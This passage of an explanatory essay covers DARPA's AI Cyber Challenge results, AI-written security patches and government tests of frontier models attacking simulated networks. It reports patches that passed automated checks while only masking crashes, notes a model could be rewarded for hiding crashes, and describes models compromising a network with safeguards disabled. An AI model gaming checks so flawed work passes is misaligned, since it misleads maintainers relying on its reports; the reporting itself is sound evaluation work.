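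*SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang and colleagues, counts 48 scored challenges containing 63 planted flaws. The systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models, which the 2016 teams did not have.

In AIxCC, the machines no longer attacked each other. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defined a vulnerability as anything that let an input crash the software through a harness, a small program that feeds data into a larger one. This was closer to the 2015 qualifier, which also tested for crashes, than to the 2016 final, in which an attack had to take control of a program or leak a secret.

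The checks on patches became stricter. A patch had to pass functional tests, some of them written by the organisers, and stop the crashing inputs that any team had submitted for the same flaw. The organisers also assessed patches manually, according to *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug.

DARPA also changed the incentives. A system that did nothing scored zero. A patch earned up to 6 points and a proof of a flaw up to 2, and both earned fewer points as the deadline approached. If half of a team's submissions for a challenge were wrong, the team lost 6 percent of its score for that challenge.

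| Team | Points for proving flaws | Points for patches | Accuracy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
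| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

The totals include points for assessing reports of possible flaws and for matching each flaw with its patch.

DARPA announced that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, all the teams together found 22 of 59 and patched 15, according to lkmidas. The improvement is large, but the finalists also had hundreds of times more money to spend on each run.

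The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws in ten projects and report that the systems patched 12 of them. Other accounts, such as *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026), count 18.

### What language models added

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same challenges to see how much the newer methods had contributed. The fuzzer could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that it could not, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models.

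The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Many of the Java flaws required input in a complicated format, such as a PDF containing a form or a particular kind of spreadsheet. Random changes rarely produce a valid file of this kind. A language model can read the code, work out which format it expects and write a small program to produce a suitable file.

The workers in the HaCRS study had helped Mechanical Phish in a similar way. Language models later supplied at least some of the intuition that the study predicted researchers would automate.

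The language models also kept making mistakes in calculations such as XOR, bit shifts and encryption, a weakness that the 2016 machines did not share. Two of the flaws that no system found lay behind such calculations. Symbolic execution handles exact work like simple XOR and shift operations well, so combining the two methods might do better than either alone.

Some of the models' success depended on help from the contest. For 15 of the 22 flaws, the organizers gave the machines a recent code change and had them look for what it had broken. This is a realistic task in software maintenance, but it is easier than searching a whole project.

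### Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested two patching systems under ideal conditions, giving each an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report. The systems were Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent (a language model that can run tools and act on the results), and MultiRetrieval, an agent specialised in security patches. Both used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

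Software first checked that the patched project compiled, no longer crashed and passed its functional tests. Two people then spent two person-weeks reviewing every patch by hand.

| Patching system | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 |

More than a third of Claude Code's apparent successes were wrong, and so were nearly half of MultiRetrieval's. Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions but didn't fix the mistake that caused it. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour. Another removed an instruction that released memory, so the program used more and more memory as it ran.

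The 2016 tests would probably have missed the faults in some of these patches too, since they could not detect damage to a feature they never exercised. Such mistakes matter more if developers use these tests to train a model, because the model would then earn a reward for hiding a crash.

Later work has not settled how good automatic patches are. The 2026 survey *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* concludes that language-model agents can find and confirm flaws as correctly as experts. It calls repair the least measured part of the field, since much of the evidence that patches are valid comes from the systems' own developers.

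Software maintainers provide a slower but stronger check when they decide whether to accept a patch. According to the survey, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. Language models can also review patches, but on one benchmark a model agreed with a careful human reader in only 85 percent of cases.

### Systems that stopped partway through

Stability affected the ranking much more in 2025 than in 2016. In 2016, Mayhem stalled halfway through the final and still won. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori competed well at first but stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases. Team Atlanta's system kept running and built most of its lead after its rivals had stopped. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

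Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. They also found nine flaws that no finalist fixed in the contest but that at least one of their two patching systems could fix in the laboratory. In one case, Team Atlanta's system included the agent that could write the patch, but it allowed only 30 minutes per flaw, and compiling Wireshark used up most of that time.

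The experience of 42-b3yond-6ug shows how hard this kind of problem is to avoid. In the semifinal, its system scored nothing on some challenges because of errors compiling them. For the final, the team's mentor put stability ahead of new ideas, and its members built their own test cases from more than 80 projects.

After DARPA clarified its rules on duplicate patches, the team had to write new software shortly before the deadline to choose and submit patches, which lkmidas calls a nightmare for testing. Its system earned the second-highest score for proving flaws and the second-lowest for patches. Zhang and colleagues trace the low patch score to a bug in the submission software.

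This strongly supports the view that unfinished engineering was a large part of the problem in 2016. It also supports a version of the builders' argument. Some challenges installed their own copy of a testing tool, which bypassed the one the finalists' systems had prepared. A programmer would probably have noticed and made a small adjustment. The systems' language models could understand unfamiliar code, but much of the software around them still followed fixed plans.

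### AI agents in contests for people

The AI Cyber Challenge had no human competitors, but hacking contests in the summer of 2026 allow a more direct comparison, with mixed results. An AI entrant placed 18th in the general division of the two-day Codegate final in Seoul. Yoo (2026), writing for the Korean outlet Newsway, cites the assessment that the entrant still could not match human strategy and judgement on complex problems.

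*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes data from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests. Teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more of them.

Comparisons between autonomous systems and human teams are becoming harder to interpret. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the strongest teams now work with AI agents and that more teams are completing every challenge. An autonomous system that finishes behind them may be losing to people who use a similar model. In 2016, Shellphish was the only human team that played with help from a machine from DARPA's contest.

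*CyberBinGym* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2016 task. It has 100 tasks in which agents must find and exploit flaws without source code, and it scores the two steps separately. In the main test, there were 22 tasks for which at least one agent produced a working exploit. The agents could compare each vulnerable binary with a patched one to see what had changed, which the machines of 2016 could not do with a new program.

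The strongest agent in *CyberBinGym* stood out more for working out what an attacker could do with a flaw than for triggering it. If a flaw at first caused only a crash, an agent could explore related code for a way to gain more control. Mechanical Phish could not look for a better starting point in this way, which was one reason it turned so few of its crashes into exploits.

### From single tasks to whole attacks

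The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested AI models on separate puzzles and on a complete simulated attack. According to the news site gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level puzzles, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent. On a simulated company network, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

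A simple calculation shows how a system can do well on separate tasks and badly on a whole attack. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the system gets each one right 70 percent of the time. If any mistake ends the attack, its chance of success is

0.7^10 ≈ 3 percent

Now suppose that the system notices each failure and can try each step up to three times. Its chance of completing one step rises to 1 − 0.3^3, or 97.3 percent, and its chance of completing the attack is

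0.973^10 ≈ 76 percent

In the second case, the system is no better at any individual attempt, but it succeeds far more often because it can recover from mistakes. Real steps are not independent, and some mistakes are permanent, but the example shows why a score on separate tasks can be a poor guide to performance on a whole job. Mayhem could repeat a search indefinitely, but it could not recover from the swapped records because it did not detect the error.

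Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of a newer OpenAI model on both separate tasks and full attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 separate tasks at least once. On the full scenarios, which required planning and recovery from failures, its average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's two results exaggerates the gap, because a single success is enough for a separate task to count as solved.

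In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute worked with a security firm for five months to design, build and secure it.

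Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier network tests.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show how the models would perform against defenders who can detect an intruder, change the system and counterattack, as the human teams could at DEF CON.

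Even so, the models completed parts of an intrusion that DARPA left out of the 2016 contest. They had to find their own route through a network and could repair a broken tool without waiting for its builder. This counts against the idea that machines are inherently too inflexible for a whole attack. It also confirms that a program can check a long task, since software can determine whether an attacker has taken over a network.

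Walker's hope for a machine that could compete with the best people looks much closer to coming true, though not quite in the way his comparison with chess suggested. The newest systems use some tools of the kind the 2016 teams developed, but their ability to plan and adapt comes from language models, which grew out of a different line of research.

### Better checks or greater general ability

Some evidence suggests the later gains came from general ability. The AI Security Institute has said hacking skill is emerging from general improvements in AI, according to gentic.news. In the patching test by Zhang and colleagues, the general-purpose Claude Code correctly fixed 33 flaws, slightly more than the specialised agent's 31. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge also relied mostly on general commercial models, and only one team used a model it had trained further.

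Better checks also helped. The finalists with more accurate patches had generally tested them against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or used a language model to review them. These checks improve what a system submits by filtering out bad patches, without changing the model.

Finer checks could also make better training signals. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides exploiting a known flaw into 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running the attacker's code, each checked by software. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) likewise gives partial credit, on the grounds that pass or fail is too coarse to show how capable an agent is.

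Partial credit can make a search much faster. The fuzzer AFL, for example, could find a four-byte number quickly only if the program checked it one byte at a time. A model learning to build exploits would benefit in the same way from credit for each step.

General ability is also hard to separate from automatic checks because developers use those checks to produce it. They train models on mathematics and programming problems that software can mark, and a model may use what it learns there to analyse a program or repair a tool. It would be useful to know whether the gains in hacking came from training on security tasks or carried over from other subjects.

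One way to find out is to keep the same check but change the targets. noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on the public version of *ExploitBench* but 39 percent on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The model may have learned from the older flaws or from published exploits for them, the newer flaws may have been harder, or both. Testing human experts on both sets would help to tell these explanations apart.

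Another test is to compare progress on tasks that software can mark and tasks that require human judgement. If training on checks is responsible, models should improve more at finding flaws than at writing patches that a maintainer would accept. The survey's findings fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence because people also know less about patch quality.

The most direct experiment would be to train two copies of the same model, including automatically graded security tasks in the training of only one, and test both on new targets. Only a few companies could do this with a leading model.

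Outside researchers could run a cheaper test with the 2016 format. They could write new programs for DECREE, since DARPA published the originals and a current model may have seen them or their solutions. They could then swap the sender and receiver in the traffic records without warning. Rebert had to spend a night fixing the same swap for Mayhem, and the test would show whether a current agent can notice and correct it alone.
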